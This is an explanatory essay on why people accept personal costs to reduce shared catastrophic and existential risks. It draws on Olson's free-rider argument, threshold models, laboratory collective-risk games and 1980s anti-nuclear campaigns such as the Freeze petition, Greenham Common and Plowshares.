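# Mobilising people to accept personal costs for existential risk reduction

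## Why a shared danger gives each person little reason to pay

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence are the usual examples. Catastrophic risk is a broader category that covers any risk of very large harm across many countries, whether or not humanity would recover. Covid-19 was a catastrophe in this sense but came nowhere near causing extinction. Much of what researchers know about sacrifice when people face a shared danger comes from catastrophic risks, and it is often unclear how much of it applies to existential ones.

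Governments and companies bear much of the expense of reducing these risks, but individuals bear some of it too. A personal cost is whatever someone gives up by taking part, whether money, time, career, social standing, liberty or health. Donors have given away a fixed share of their income for life. Physicists turned down missile-defence grants in the 1980s. Employees of AI companies have given up unvested shares, which the company had promised them but which would become theirs only later. Climate protesters have gone to prison, and healthy young adults have let doctors infect them with the covid-19 virus. Some people gave up only comfort, which also counts when it lasts for months, as it did for the women who camped outside an English airbase through the winter.

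Safety from a shared danger is a public good, meaning that nobody can keep it from people who did not contribute to it. A treaty that prevents a nuclear war protects the people who ignored the campaign for it as fully as those who went to jail for it. This tempts people to free ride, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. Social scientists call it a collective action problem when everyone would gain if all contributed, but each person does better by not contributing.

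### Olson's argument

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that unless a group is quite small, or coercion or some other special device is at work, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests". He rejected political theorists' long-held assumption that people with a common interest would tend to act on it, much as a single person acts on a private interest. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that Olson's claim soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

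*The Free Rider Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents the reasoning as a dilemma. If the good is in short supply, one person's contribution will not make up the shortfall. If there is already enough of it, that person can have it without contributing. Either way, the person gains nothing by contributing. An earlier edition of the entry uses air pollution as an example. One driver's cleaner exhaust changes the air too little for anyone, including the driver, to notice.

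A line of algebra makes the argument easier to inspect. A self-interested person contributes only if

p × B + S > C

where p is the change in probability that the person's own act makes, B is the value to that person of averting the danger, S is any private reward for taking part, and C is the cost. Suppose that someone values escape from the danger at $1 million, and that their contribution raises the chance of escape by one in a hundred million. Then p × B is one cent. With no private reward, a self-interested person should refuse to give up two cents for the cause, let alone an afternoon. To justify a $100 donation on these terms, p would have to be one in ten thousand, and to justify losing a job worth $100,000 it would have to be one in ten.

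Raising B to $10 million raises the benefit only to ten cents, and most people could not pay $10 million for anything. The reason to contribute is weak because p is so small and almost all of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose 100 million people are in the same position, their contributions simply add up, and the danger disappears if every one of them gives $100. Each would then get something worth $1 million for $100. But a person who holds out while the rest pay keeps the $100 and loses only a cent's worth of safety. Each contribution does $1 million worth of good in total, but the contributor receives only one hundred-millionth of it.

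Someone who counts every person's benefit equally would value the same act at $80 million across eight billion people, and many effective altruists reason in roughly this way about their income and careers. Olson's result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that people are self-interested. Yet people do contribute, so either their p is bigger than it looks, S matters more than one might think, or something the inequality leaves out motivates them. Each possibility has its own literature.

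### Private rewards and a determined few

Olson's answer was the selective incentive, a reward that only contributors receive or a penalty that only non-contributors face. A wage rise won by a trade union goes to every worker in the plant, members or not, so a union attracts members by offering legal help or insurance that outsiders cannot get, or by persuading the employer to hire only members. States use penalties, as in pollution laws, which exist because appealing to each polluter's interest in clean air fails.

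Campaigns against existential risk cannot fine anyone, but they can offer friendship, a sense of purpose, the respect of people whose opinion the recruit values and, in a few fields, a salaried job. Someone who earns a good wage for work on a risk may make no net sacrifice. Selective incentives also work against campaigns. For example, an employer who withholds unvested shares from anyone who leaves is offering a large private reward for staying.

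This answer has two weaknesses. First, somebody has to fund the incentives, and funding them is itself a contribution to a public good, so Olson's problem applies there too. Second, S can be defined too broadly. If the warm feeling of having done right counts as a private reward, then every sacrifice satisfies the inequality after the fact, and the inequality no longer predicts who will act.

The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell, who developed a theory of critical mass with colleagues from the mid-1980s, objected that Olson's argument concerns the typical member of a group, while collective action usually starts with atypical members. Their critical mass is a small set of people with unusual interest or resources who contribute a great deal while most others contribute little or nothing. Its effect depends on how contributions turn into results. For some goods, the first contributions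 achieve the most, so a few keen people supply the good and the rest can safely leave it to them. For others, such as a campaign that needs an office, a legal fund and a name before anyone listens to it, early contributions achieve almost nothing and each later one is worth more than the one before. Such a cause may never start, but if a critical mass covers the start-up costs, p rises for everyone who comes afterwards.

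Oliver and Marwell also reversed Olson's point about group size. When a good costs the same however many people enjoy it, a larger population is more likely to contain the few people rich or determined enough to supply it. Protection from extinction is a good of this kind, since saving eight billion people from an asteroid costs no more than saving one billion.

An engineer whose resignation would shift the odds of disaster by one in ten thousand has ten thousand times the influence in the example above. If B is $1 million, that shift is worth $100 to the engineer, far less than the job. Heterogeneity can explain why an influential person would make a small contribution. But with numbers anything like these, a critical mass of people making large contributions has to consist of people who aren't motivated only by their own benefit.

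### Waiting for others to move

The inequality treats each decision as independent of the others. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modelled decisions whose costs and benefits depend on how many other people are already acting. His main example was a riot, where the chance of arrest falls as the crowd grows. A person's participation threshold is the number of others who must already be acting before that person joins. In Granovetter's model, this is the point where the person's benefits begin to exceed the costs. A few people, whom he called instigators, have a threshold of zero and will start alone. Others will join only after most of the crowd has.

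In Granovetter's example, each of 100 people in a square has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the chain continues until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with one rioter, because nobody would join after seeing only one other person riot. The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker watched by solid citizens in the second.

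Let F(x) be the share of the population whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share taking part at time t. Then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], and participation comes to rest where F(r) = r. Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve with a mean of 25 in a crowd of 100. Running his equation on such a curve gives the same kind of jump as the even spread. With a standard deviation of 12, about four people end up acting. With a standard deviation of 13, everyone does, though the average person is just as reluctant. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* recounts that the economist Thomas Schelling, whose work Granovetter built on, found that such a population may have several resting points.

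Public quiet about a danger is therefore poor evidence of indifference. Granovetter himself said the model is most useful where people, on average, strongly favour an action but nobody takes it. He did not try to explain where thresholds come from, and an organiser can seldom see how they are distributed, so a campaign can learn from the model that small differences in thresholds may decide whether people act, but not which differences matter.

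The model fits some actions better than others. Workers deciding whether to strike watch how many colleagues have committed, and Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to wait for more colleagues to join than teachers with tenure would. Numbers matter in the same way for an open letter from a company's staff, a mass resignation or a blockade, because a thousand people are harder to punish than three. A donor, however, gives up the same money whether ten others give or ten thousand. Donors may still want others to give for reasons of fairness, and this willingness to contribute if enough others do is called conditional cooperation. An assurance contract, a pledge that binds its signers only once a stated number have signed, could close the gap in the second crowd. All 100 people in that square would act if the other 99 did, so a pledge that took effect at 100 signatures could bring them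 all out.

Thresholds also change the calculation for whoever acts first, because the instigator's p includes the effect of everyone who follows. That could be 99 people, as in the first crowd, or none, as in the second, and the instigator cannot tell which crowd is present. A visible sacrifice may also matter more than its direct effect because it can influence others as a costly signal, an act people believe because someone insincere would be unlikely to do it. A physicist who turns down a grant gives colleagues stronger evidence of conviction than one who only complains. The influence can also be unfavourable. Sociologists use the term radical flank effect for the change, up or down, in support for moderate groups caused by a more extreme group in the same cause. If support falls, the p of a dramatic act could be negative.

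### Anger, identity and the belief that the group can win

Psychologists have mostly studied the question by asking people what they feel and then whether they protest. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) pooled 182 independent samples from this research, up to the middle of 2007. Of these, 65 measured a sense of injustice, 53 measured efficacy (the belief that the group can change its situation by acting together) and 64 measured identification with the group. The average correlations with collective action were .35 for injustice, .34 for efficacy and .38 for identity, which are medium-sized by psychology's usual conventions. Each motive alone is associated with roughly 12 to 14 per cent of the variation in collective action.

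The correlations behind these averages varied widely between samples. Feelings of injustice, such as anger or resentment, had a correlation of .49 with action, compared with .31 for the other injustice measures, most of which recorded only a judgement that the situation was unfair. Identifying with a movement, or as an activist, predicted action better (.43) than identifying with the disadvantaged group (.34). In the proposed model, identity leads people to act both directly and by increasing their anger and confidence. Experiments and studies that followed people over time gave averages close to those of one-off surveys, which is some reassurance that the motives are not just justifications people supply afterwards.

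In these samples, people who expected the group to succeed were on average more willing to join it. This efficacy result is hard to explain with Olson's argument, because believing that "together we can change this" does not raise any one person's p. A consistent free rider who believed it would be even more willing to stay at home.

Van Zomeren and colleagues, however, counted approval of protest and the intention to protest as "action" alongside protest itself, and the behaviour they included could be as minor as signing a petition. *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model* (Agostini and van Zomeren, 2021) is a much larger synthesis, covering 403 samples and 123,707 people. It found that identity had a correlation of .43 with action where researchers had measured intentions or attitudes, and .30 where they had measured behaviour. The correlation dropped from .39 to .25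 for injustice and from .40 to .24 for efficacy. For moral conviction, which the synthesis added as a fourth motive, it was about .35 in both cases. That would be an important finding for anyone asking people to make large sacrifices on principle, but it rests on only ten behavioural results.

The research also comes almost entirely from democracies where activism is relatively safe, according to *Resistance in Repressive Contexts* (2021). Nearly all of it concerns groups with a grievance against somebody, such as women, ethnic minorities or students facing higher fees. An existential risk threatens everyone, so there is no wronged minority to identify with and often no obvious culprit to be angry at. A campaign can try to supply both by accusing a company or government of risking other people's lives. These meta-analyses can't show whether this kind of anger moves people as strongly as anger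 over their own wages or rights.

### Who got on the bus to Mississippi

The standard reference for evidence about people who took serious personal risks is a study of the American civil rights movement. In the summer of 1964, the Freedom Summer project brought volunteers, most of them white students from northern colleges, to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach in improvised schools. This was high-risk activism, which exposes people to arrest, injury, dismissal or similar serious losses. Within ten days, white supremacists had murdered three project workers. By the end of the summer, according to the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, a fourth person had died and hundreds of participants had experienced bombings, beatings and arrests.

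The sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 paper, *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism*, used surviving application forms to compare 720 people who went to Mississippi with 241 who applied but did not go. About one applicant in four withdrew. Because all 961 had cared enough to volunteer, this comparison explains more than one between activists and the general public, which would mainly show that activists care more about the cause.

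The people who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in that they belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work before, and had stronger and more numerous ties to other participants. McAdam concluded that conviction disposes people to take part, while past activism and supportive networks lead them to act on it.

The comparison suggests that among people who already agree with a cause, agreement is a poor guide to who will accept the danger, and connections are a better one. It does not show that beliefs are unimportant, because people who were lukewarm about civil rights did not apply, which removed most of the variation in belief. The link between connections and accepting danger is also only a correlation. Students who were more committed in ways that an application form does not capture may have made more activist friends because of that commitment.

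Still, the finding fits with the theories above. A friend who is going to Mississippi is a selective incentive, because a volunteer who backs out has to explain why to that friend. The friend also lowers the number of strangers the volunteer needs to see join first. Neither effect requires the volunteer to believe that one more person will change the outcome, so both can help campaigns in which one more person probably won't.

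### What is different about existential risk

Wages, civil rights and clean air are public goods too, and people have organised for all of them. Organising against existential risk is harder, partly because human extinction has no precedent, so there is no record from which to estimate how likely it is or how much a given campaign reduces the odds. The p in Olson's inequality is therefore a guess about how much an act changes a probability that is itself a guess. Campaigners also have no survivors to give testimony and no anniversary to mark with a march. A community can shun a strike-breaker after the strike is over, but nobody would be left after an extinction to shun free riders, so people would have to penalise them while the danger is still hypothetical. The closest thing to a controlled test comes from laboratory games in which economists staged small losses of money to see how groups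 behave when a shared disaster is only probable.

If humanity survives, most of the people who benefit may be people not yet born, possibly in enormous numbers, who cannot donate, vote or march now. A movement of workers or of a minority can recruit from nearly everyone who stands to benefit, but a movement against extinction can recruit only from people alive now, who will receive a small part of the benefit and must bear the whole burden. For the self-interested person in Olson's model, the unborn add nothing to B. They count only for people who already care about them. This need not defeat a campaign, since the deaths of everyone now living would be reason enough for most people to want the danger gone. But the number of future lives at stake, which makes the stakes look largest, gives a self-interested person no further reason to contribute.

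Finally, if a campaign averts a catastrophe, the world afterwards looks much like one in which the danger was never real and the sacrifices were wasted. The year-2000 computer fault is a much smaller example. Programmers spent years repairing systems, little failed on 1 January, and people still argue over whether the repairs worked or the alarm was overdone. Confidence that the group can win is one of the better predictors of protest, and movements usually build it from victories that members can see. Campaigners against existential risk have to build it from intermediate results, such as a signed treaty, a withdrawn missile or a new law, and must rely on argument to link these to a lower chance of extinction.

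## Experiments in which people pay to avert a shared loss

Economists and biologists have studied small versions of this problem in the laboratory. They give a group of people some money and let them contribute part of it to prevent a shared loss. If the group pays too little, its members lose some or all of what they kept. The researchers can set the size of the danger and decide what the players know about it, which nobody can do with a real catastrophe.

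### The collective-risk game

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put people in groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the researchers spent it on a newspaper advertisement about climate change and the players took home whatever they had kept. If it fell short, a random draw decided whether all six lost everything they had kept. The chance of losing was 10, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the experiment, and the players knew it from the start.

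If all six players pay €2 a round, the fund reaches €120 and each keeps €20. If nobody pays in the 90 per cent version, each player holds €40 but has a 90 per cent chance of losing it, so the average payout is €4. If five players pay €2 every round and the sixth pays €2 only every other round, the fund stops at €110. The five then hold €20 each and the sixth holds €30, but with the same 90 per cent risk, their average payouts are only €2 and €3. Another €10 from the sixth player would have guaranteed everyone €20.

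When the chance of loss was 90 per cent, half of the ten groups reached the target, and the others fell slightly short. At 50 per cent, one group in ten reached the target, and at 10 per cent none did.

At 10 per cent, failing made sense for players who cared only about money, because a group that paid nothing went home with €36 a head on average, against €20 for a group that paid in full. At 50 per cent the two averages were equal. Only the 90 per cent version tests whether people will pay for safety that is clearly worth its price, and half the groups still failed in that version. The 10 per cent results do not mean that people will ignore a one-in-ten chance of extinction, because safety in the game cost players half their money.

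One obstacle was that the six players could reach €120 through many different combinations of contributions, so each had a reason to hold back and hope the others would make up the difference. A group that waited too long could no longer reach the target. For example, if the fund held €90 after nine rounds, it would reach only €114 even if all six players paid the maximum in the final round.

Later versions varied how much money players had and what they could tell one another. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* gave players between €20 and €60 instead of €40 each, and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also examined how rich and poor players divided the contributions. In both, poorer players contributed a disproportionate share. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players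 could tell each other how they felt and what they expected to happen. The messages did not change the behaviour of committed free riders, but they helped cooperative players keep paying after the group had fallen behind. A campaign that worked the same way would help existing supporters keep contributing but would not win new ones.

### Not knowing how much is enough

Milinski's players knew exactly how much their group had to contribute to avoid the loss. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how much that knowledge matters, using 400 students in groups of ten at the University of Magdeburg. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at 10 cents and ten at €1. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and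 pledged individual contributions, neither of which was binding, and then chose once how many chips to buy.

An equal share of 150 chips is 15 per player, which costs each player €6. When players knew both the threshold and the loss, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the two that failed, one player had bought far fewer chips than pledged. When players knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it. When they knew the loss but knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, all ten groups suffered the loss, and the average group bought 77 chips, too few to reach even the lowest possible threshold. All ten groups also suffered the loss when both the threshold and the loss were uncertain.

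The difference comes from what a single player's chips can achieve. Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine players have bought 135. The tenth player can prevent everyone from losing €15 by buying 15 chips for €6, so even a selfish player would buy them. Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not change this, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, is more than the €6 cost.

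If the threshold may lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to a buyer who stands to lose €15. The buyer also receives 5 cents for the chip, so an expensive chip returns 20 cents for €1, but it is worth €2 to the group. The group therefore does best if it buys all 200 chips, while each member does best by not buying the expensive ones. When the threshold was known, each contribution was decisive. Uncertainty brought back the problem Olson described, in which each contribution is too small to be worth making.

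In a follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how much uncertainty it takes to do this. Let X be the loss, c the price of an expensive chip, b the payment each player receives per chip, and R the width of the range in which the threshold may lie. If everyone else is doing their part, a player who holds back one chip saves c − b and raises the chance of disaster by 1/R. Paying is in the player's own interest only if

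X / R ≥ c − b, which is the same as R ≤ X / (c − b)

With a loss of €15, a price of €1 and a payment of 5 cents, the limit is 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Cooperation should therefore survive a range of 10 chips and fail at a range of 20. The results came close to that:

| Where players knew the threshold lay | Groups that removed the danger entirely | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
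|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 chips | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that did not remove the danger entirely still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping it. The table also shows that pledges became less meaningful as the range widened. When players knew the threshold, they used pledges to tell each other what they would do. With wider ranges, they used them more to persuade the others to contribute.

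This is discouraging for campaigns against existential risk, because nobody knows where the thresholds are. Scientists cannot say how many nuclear explosions civilisation could survive, and the plausible range is wide. A campaign that dwells on how terrible the outcome would be gives people information that made no significant difference in these games. A red line might help more, but only if people believe that the danger begins there. Barrett and Dannenberg doubted that science could narrow the uncertainty about the climate far enough or soon enough. They recommended enforcement instead, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In Olson's terms, those restrictions are selective incentives for countries.

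The players were less selfish than the theory assumed. It predicted that nobody would buy chips when the range was wide, but Barrett and Dannenberg found that with the threshold between 100 and 200, 36 per cent of players bought exactly ten, the number available at the low price. These players gave up €1 for the group but refused to pay ten times as much for each further chip. Many campaigners would recognise the pattern, with plenty of people willing to sign something but few willing to make a larger sacrifice.

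### Paying for people who come later

The players in these games were protecting themselves as well as each other, but *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) removed the motive of self-protection. Five players, called a generation, shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next five players if the group took no more than 50 in total; otherwise, every later generation got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 per cent chance that another would follow. A player who took 10 units instead of 20 gave up half of the possible earnings to benefit strangers who could not repay them.

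Without any rules, 68 per cent of players took 10 units or fewer. Yet of the 18 pools that had a second generation, only four were still full for that generation, two for the third and none for the fourth. A minority of heavy takers had emptied most of the pools. If each player has a 68 per cent chance of showing restraint, the chance that all five do so is only about 15 per cent.

In another version, each player voted on how much to take and everyone then received the median, the middle of the five votes. All 20 pools lasted through every generation. If each player had still favoured restraint with 68 per cent probability, the chance of at least three in five doing so would have been about 81 per cent, so majority rule alone would have saved most of the pools. Voting also raised the share of players choosing restraint to 88 per cent, probably because nobody had to fear being the only one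 to make the sacrifice.

Voting worked because most players already cared enough about the next generation to give something up, and the rule stopped the others from undoing their restraint. It did not make selfish people generous, since a selfish player would vote for 20 units.

Most of the benefit of voting disappeared when the vote bound only three players and left the other two free to take what they liked. If three players take 10 units each, only 20 units remain within the limit, and one free player can take them all. Hauser and colleagues used the players' real decisions to simulate 10,000 pools under each rule. After 15 generations, 84 per cent survived when the vote bound everyone, against 1.5 per cent when it bound only three players. Assurance contracts have the same weakness, because they bind only the people who sign. However, the game is harsher than most real dangers, because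 a single greedy player could ruin the pool, whereas one person who refuses to give to a campaign does not cancel out what the others have given.

### Small stakes and anonymous players

No player gave up anything they had owned before the experiment. Barrett and Dannenberg set aside €20 for each student so that nobody could lose their own money, and each student could spend at most €11 on the group. Such games cannot show whether someone would give up a salary or go to prison, because spending €11 does not threaten a person's career or their ability to support a family.

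The games also leave out much of what seems to move people in real campaigns. In Magdeburg the players knew each other only by letters from A to J. They had no friends to disappoint and no company or government to be angry with. But they all accepted the danger because it was in the rules, whereas a campaign first has to persuade people that the danger is real.

The games are much better evidence of what changing one rule does than of how generous people elsewhere would be. The Magdeburg students came from the same population and played for the same average loss, so the uncertain threshold is the best explanation for the collapse in contributions. Hauser's players were short-term workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk rather than students, as the online magazine Evonomics notes, but their 68 per cent is still not an estimate of the share of humanity that would make sacrifices for future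 generations.

Short games may also make people look worse at cooperating than they are. Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on Milinski's experiment, told the news agency IPS that the groups that failed might learn to reach the target if they played again. In the follow-up to the Magdeburg experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg gave students five practice rounds before the real game, but the groups facing wide uncertainty still failed. Nobody could try again after extinction, though people can learn from smaller disasters.

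### A march in Hong Kong

In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), the economists Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked people how much they would give to a common fund at each level of giving by the others. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more, and about a third gave nothing whatever the others did. If protesters behaved in the same way, news of a large turnout would bring more people out, as Granovetter's threshold model also implies.

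Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, tested this on a real protest, Hong Kong's annual pro-democracy march on 1 July 2016. A week before the march, they asked students at one university whether they planned to go and what share of the other participants they thought planned to. The day before, they told a randomly chosen two-thirds of the students the true figure, which was 17 per cent. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone. 1,234 students completed the study.

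Compared with similar students who were not told the number, those who were told it after guessing too low raised their forecast of how many would march by about 4.5 percentage points, and their own attendance was 2.1 points lower. Those who had guessed too high lowered their forecast by about 9.5 points, and their attendance was 6.4 points higher. Students were more likely to march when they expected fewer others to, which is the reverse of conditional cooperation.

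However, only 3 per cent of the students marched, which works out at 37 people from the published percentages. Among those who had guessed too low, 8 of the 585 who were told the figure marched, compared with 10 of the 288 who were not. Among those who had guessed too high, 18 of the 248 who were told the figure marched, compared with 1 of the 113 who were not. The increase among students who had guessed too high is hard to attribute to chance. The decrease among those who had guessed too low would worry an organiser who wants to advertise a large crowd, but the evidence for it is weaker. It is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and a few students changing their minds could have erased it.

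Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons for the pattern, though they call their evidence only suggestive. A march may need a certain number of people to be effective, and anyone who thinks that number is already assured can stay home. Students also believed that the government was more likely to crack down on a bigger march. Finally, attending a small march signals conviction more strongly than attending a big one. Consistent with this last reason, among the students who marched, those who had learned that turnout would be lower than they expected had more strongly anti-authoritarian friends than those who had not been told.

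These explanations are compatible with conditional cooperation in other settings. In the usual laboratory game, each contribution does as much good as the last, so there is no point at which the group has enough. Players who match each other's contributions are also responding to fairness, whereas a student deciding whether to spend a hot day marching may be considering whether one more person is needed. Cantoni and colleagues expect their result to hold mainly for long-running movements under governments that tolerate small protests. Where any protest is illegal, or where a single uprising will either topple a regime or be crushed, they expect a large crowd to attract people because numbers offer protection.

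The students were also learning about classmates in general, and probably already knew whether their close friends were going. The experiment therefore did not test the close ties that were strongly associated with going to Mississippi in McAdam's study. A person might stay at home on hearing that thousands of strangers will march, but still go if a friend asks.

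## Nuclear weapons in the 1980s: the Freeze petition and the Greenham Common camp

In the early 1980s, millions of people joined campaigns against nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads between them, and both were adding more. In 1979 NATO, the Western military alliance, agreed to station American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe from late 1983. The Soviet Union was already deploying SS-20 missiles that threatened the same countries. Ronald Reagan, who became president in January 1981, raised military spending and talked publicly about how a limited nuclear war might go. *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (Cortright, 2022) reports that in a Gallup poll in September 1981, 70 per cent of Americans thought nuclear war was a real possibility, and 30 per cent rated the chances as "good" or "certain".

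Two kinds of campaign grew out of this fear. The American Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign asked millions of people to sign a petition, vote or spend a day demonstrating in New York. The women's peace camp at Greenham Common, an airbase in southern England, and the Plowshares movement, a network of mostly Catholic activists in the United States, asked a small number of people to sleep outdoors for months or go to prison.

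### One demand, and very little to do

Randall Forsberg, a young American defence researcher, had been speaking to peace groups since 1975 and thought they needed an achievable common goal. In 1979 she proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The historian Lawrence Wittner notes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that several large groups were already asking the United States to stop on its own. Forsberg told them that if they made the halt mutual, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you".

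An American who distrusted the Soviet Union could support the freeze because it was conditional cooperation between governments, in which the United States would stop only if the other side did. Supporters also didn't need to know one missile from another, because the whole idea, as *Framing Matters* (Common Dreams, 2012) explains, was that both sides would stop where they were, together. Cortright quotes the historian Henry Richard Maar, who called the demand "at once both conservative and radical". Neither side had to give up a weapon first, but both would stop making new ones.

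Volunteers took the Freeze resolution to places where people already met. In November 1980, activists in western Massachusetts put it on the ballot, and it won in 59 of 62 towns, in districts that chose Reagan for president on the same day. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for it. Supporters also brought it to city councils and to their own churches, unions and professional associations, so potential recruits could hear about it from acquaintances at meetings they would have attended anyway. East Coast peace groups offered to host the campaign, but the organisers put its headquarters in St Louis to keep it close to the political mainstream.

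On 12 June 1982, between 750,000 and a million people rallied in New York, in the largest political demonstration the country had seen. The Freeze petition gathered more than 2.3 million signatures. That autumn, the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which together covered about a third of the American electorate. It lost only in Arizona and in three of the localities. Wittner reports that across five polls in 1983, an average of 72 per cent of people supported a freeze and 20 per cent opposed it.

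Support for the freeze was wide but may have been shallow. *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson, 2011) cites a poll from April 1982 in which 74 per cent favoured a mutual freeze but 56 per cent had no opinion yet of Reagan's own disarmament policies. Most people said they did not want a freeze that left the Soviet Union ahead. Reagan insisted that a freeze would do so, while the campaign said the two sides were level, and few voters could check which claim was right.

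In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, while the Senate rejected a similar one. The House version was not binding, and amendments had muddled it so much that even Cortright, who has long argued that the movement was influential, concedes it did nothing to restrain the build-up. Forsberg had planned several years of local organising before anyone went to Congress. But sympathetic politicians took the idea up in March 1982, when it was suddenly popular, and the campaign had little choice but to go along.

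The people who ran this undemanding campaign had often sacrificed a lot for earlier causes. Randy Kehler, its first national coordinator, had gone to prison for resisting the Vietnam draft. These organisers were a critical mass in Oliver and Marwell's sense, and their work let everyone else take part just by signing a petition.

### What the Greenham women paid

In late summer 1981 a group of women marched from Cardiff to RAF Greenham Common, where, as Hipperson recalls in *Greenham*, the Americans planned to keep 96 cruise missiles. The marchers had meant to go home afterwards, but the march attracted little attention, so 36 women chained themselves to the fence. A camp grew up outside the gate, and in February 1982 the campers decided to make it women-only.

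The women at Greenham Common slept outdoors through English winters and lost whatever shelter they had built each time the authorities cleared the site. *Greenham Common* (1983), the camp's newsletter, describes an eviction in the spring of 1982 when a structure around a poplar tree took nine hours to destroy. Four women then spent a week in prison for refusing the court's terms for being "bound over" (promising to keep the peace). After a second eviction that September, officials dumped thousands of rocks on the camp to keep the women away, according to a chronology in *Greenham Factor*, but they returned. In November, 23 women went to prison for 14 days over the occupation of a sentry box.

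Police made 82 arrests connected with the camp in 1982 and 1,057 in 1983 (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 12 April 1984). The usual punishment was mild. Courts had convicted 608 people in the first 623 cases, most often fining them about £20, the home secretary told MPs (Hansard, 19 January 1984).

Some women could therefore have stayed out of prison by paying a small sum or making a promise, but refused. Their imprisonment was a strong costly signal because everyone could see that they could easily have avoided it. The number of women who refused is unknown. When an MP asked, a minister replied that the government had no central figures (Hansard, *Peace Protesters*).

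The pressure grew after April 1985, when the government introduced byelaws against entering the base without permission. According to Hansard for 5 March 1990, police made 2,448 arrests under them over the next five years, of which 1,503 led to charges and 812 to convictions. A few women account for many of the arrests. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled the byelaws unlawful in 1990. Katrina Howse, who lived at the camp from 1982 until it closed in 2000, served 19 prison terms. Sarah Hipperson, a midwife and magistrate, went to prison more than 20 times.

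The women also faced hardships outside the courts. Pubs near the base refused to serve them, and gangs of local men attacked them. Newspapers asked why mothers who cared so much about children were not at home with their own. In 1989 a police vehicle struck and killed Helen Thomas, a camper in her early twenties.

Greenham also offered ways to take part that took most people only a day. On 12 December 1982, 30,000 women joined hands around the nine-mile fence, and the following April about 70,000 people formed a 14-mile human chain from the base to two nearby weapons sites. The camp's residents were instigators in Granovetter's sense, and by staying there they gave people with higher thresholds a protest to join. Some visitors then found they were willing to do more. In *Base Fears*, a reporter for Magill describes watching a woman in her seventies calmly take the fence apart. When a policeman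 warned her he would have to arrest her, she said she would like that.

### How Plowshares members kept going

According to Common Dreams, Philip Berrigan, who had gone to prison for destroying military draft files during the Vietnam War, started the Plowshares movement in 1980. Its name comes from the biblical prophecy that nations will beat their swords into ploughshares. Members enter a weapons factory or military base, damage equipment, often with household hammers, and wait for the police. Only a handful of people may take part in an action.

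American courts punished Plowshares actions much more severely than English magistrates punished the Greenham women, though the examples here are from the 2000s. Nepstad's *Religion and War Resistance in the Plowshares Movement* opens with three Dominican nuns, the oldest of them 67, who set out in 2002 wearing protective suits marked "Citizens Weapons Inspection Team". Two of them received sentences of 41 and 33 months. Waging Nonviolence's *Disarm Now Plowshares receive sentencing* (2011) reports that five activists received between six and 15 months for an action in November 2009.

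The sociologist Sharon Erickson Nepstad spent three years collecting data on the movement, beginning at Jonah House, a religious community that leaders of the Catholic left had founded. She wanted to know why people kept taking part after they had learned what prison was like. Part of her answer was that members lived together. Hammering on a missile looked mad or pointless to most Americans, but it looked like an ordinary religious duty to someone who shared meals and prayers with others who had done it. Sociologists call such a setting a plausibility structure, because a belief is easier to hold when everyone nearby holds it too.

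The communities also supported the families of members in prison, according to a review of Nepstad's book in Times Higher Education. For a parent facing a year's sentence, that could matter more than any argument about nuclear strategy. Because members expected to be convicted, their households could prepare for their absence. Leaving the movement could mean losing friends and a home. In terms of Olson's inequality, communal life lowered C for those who acted and offered a large private reward for staying.

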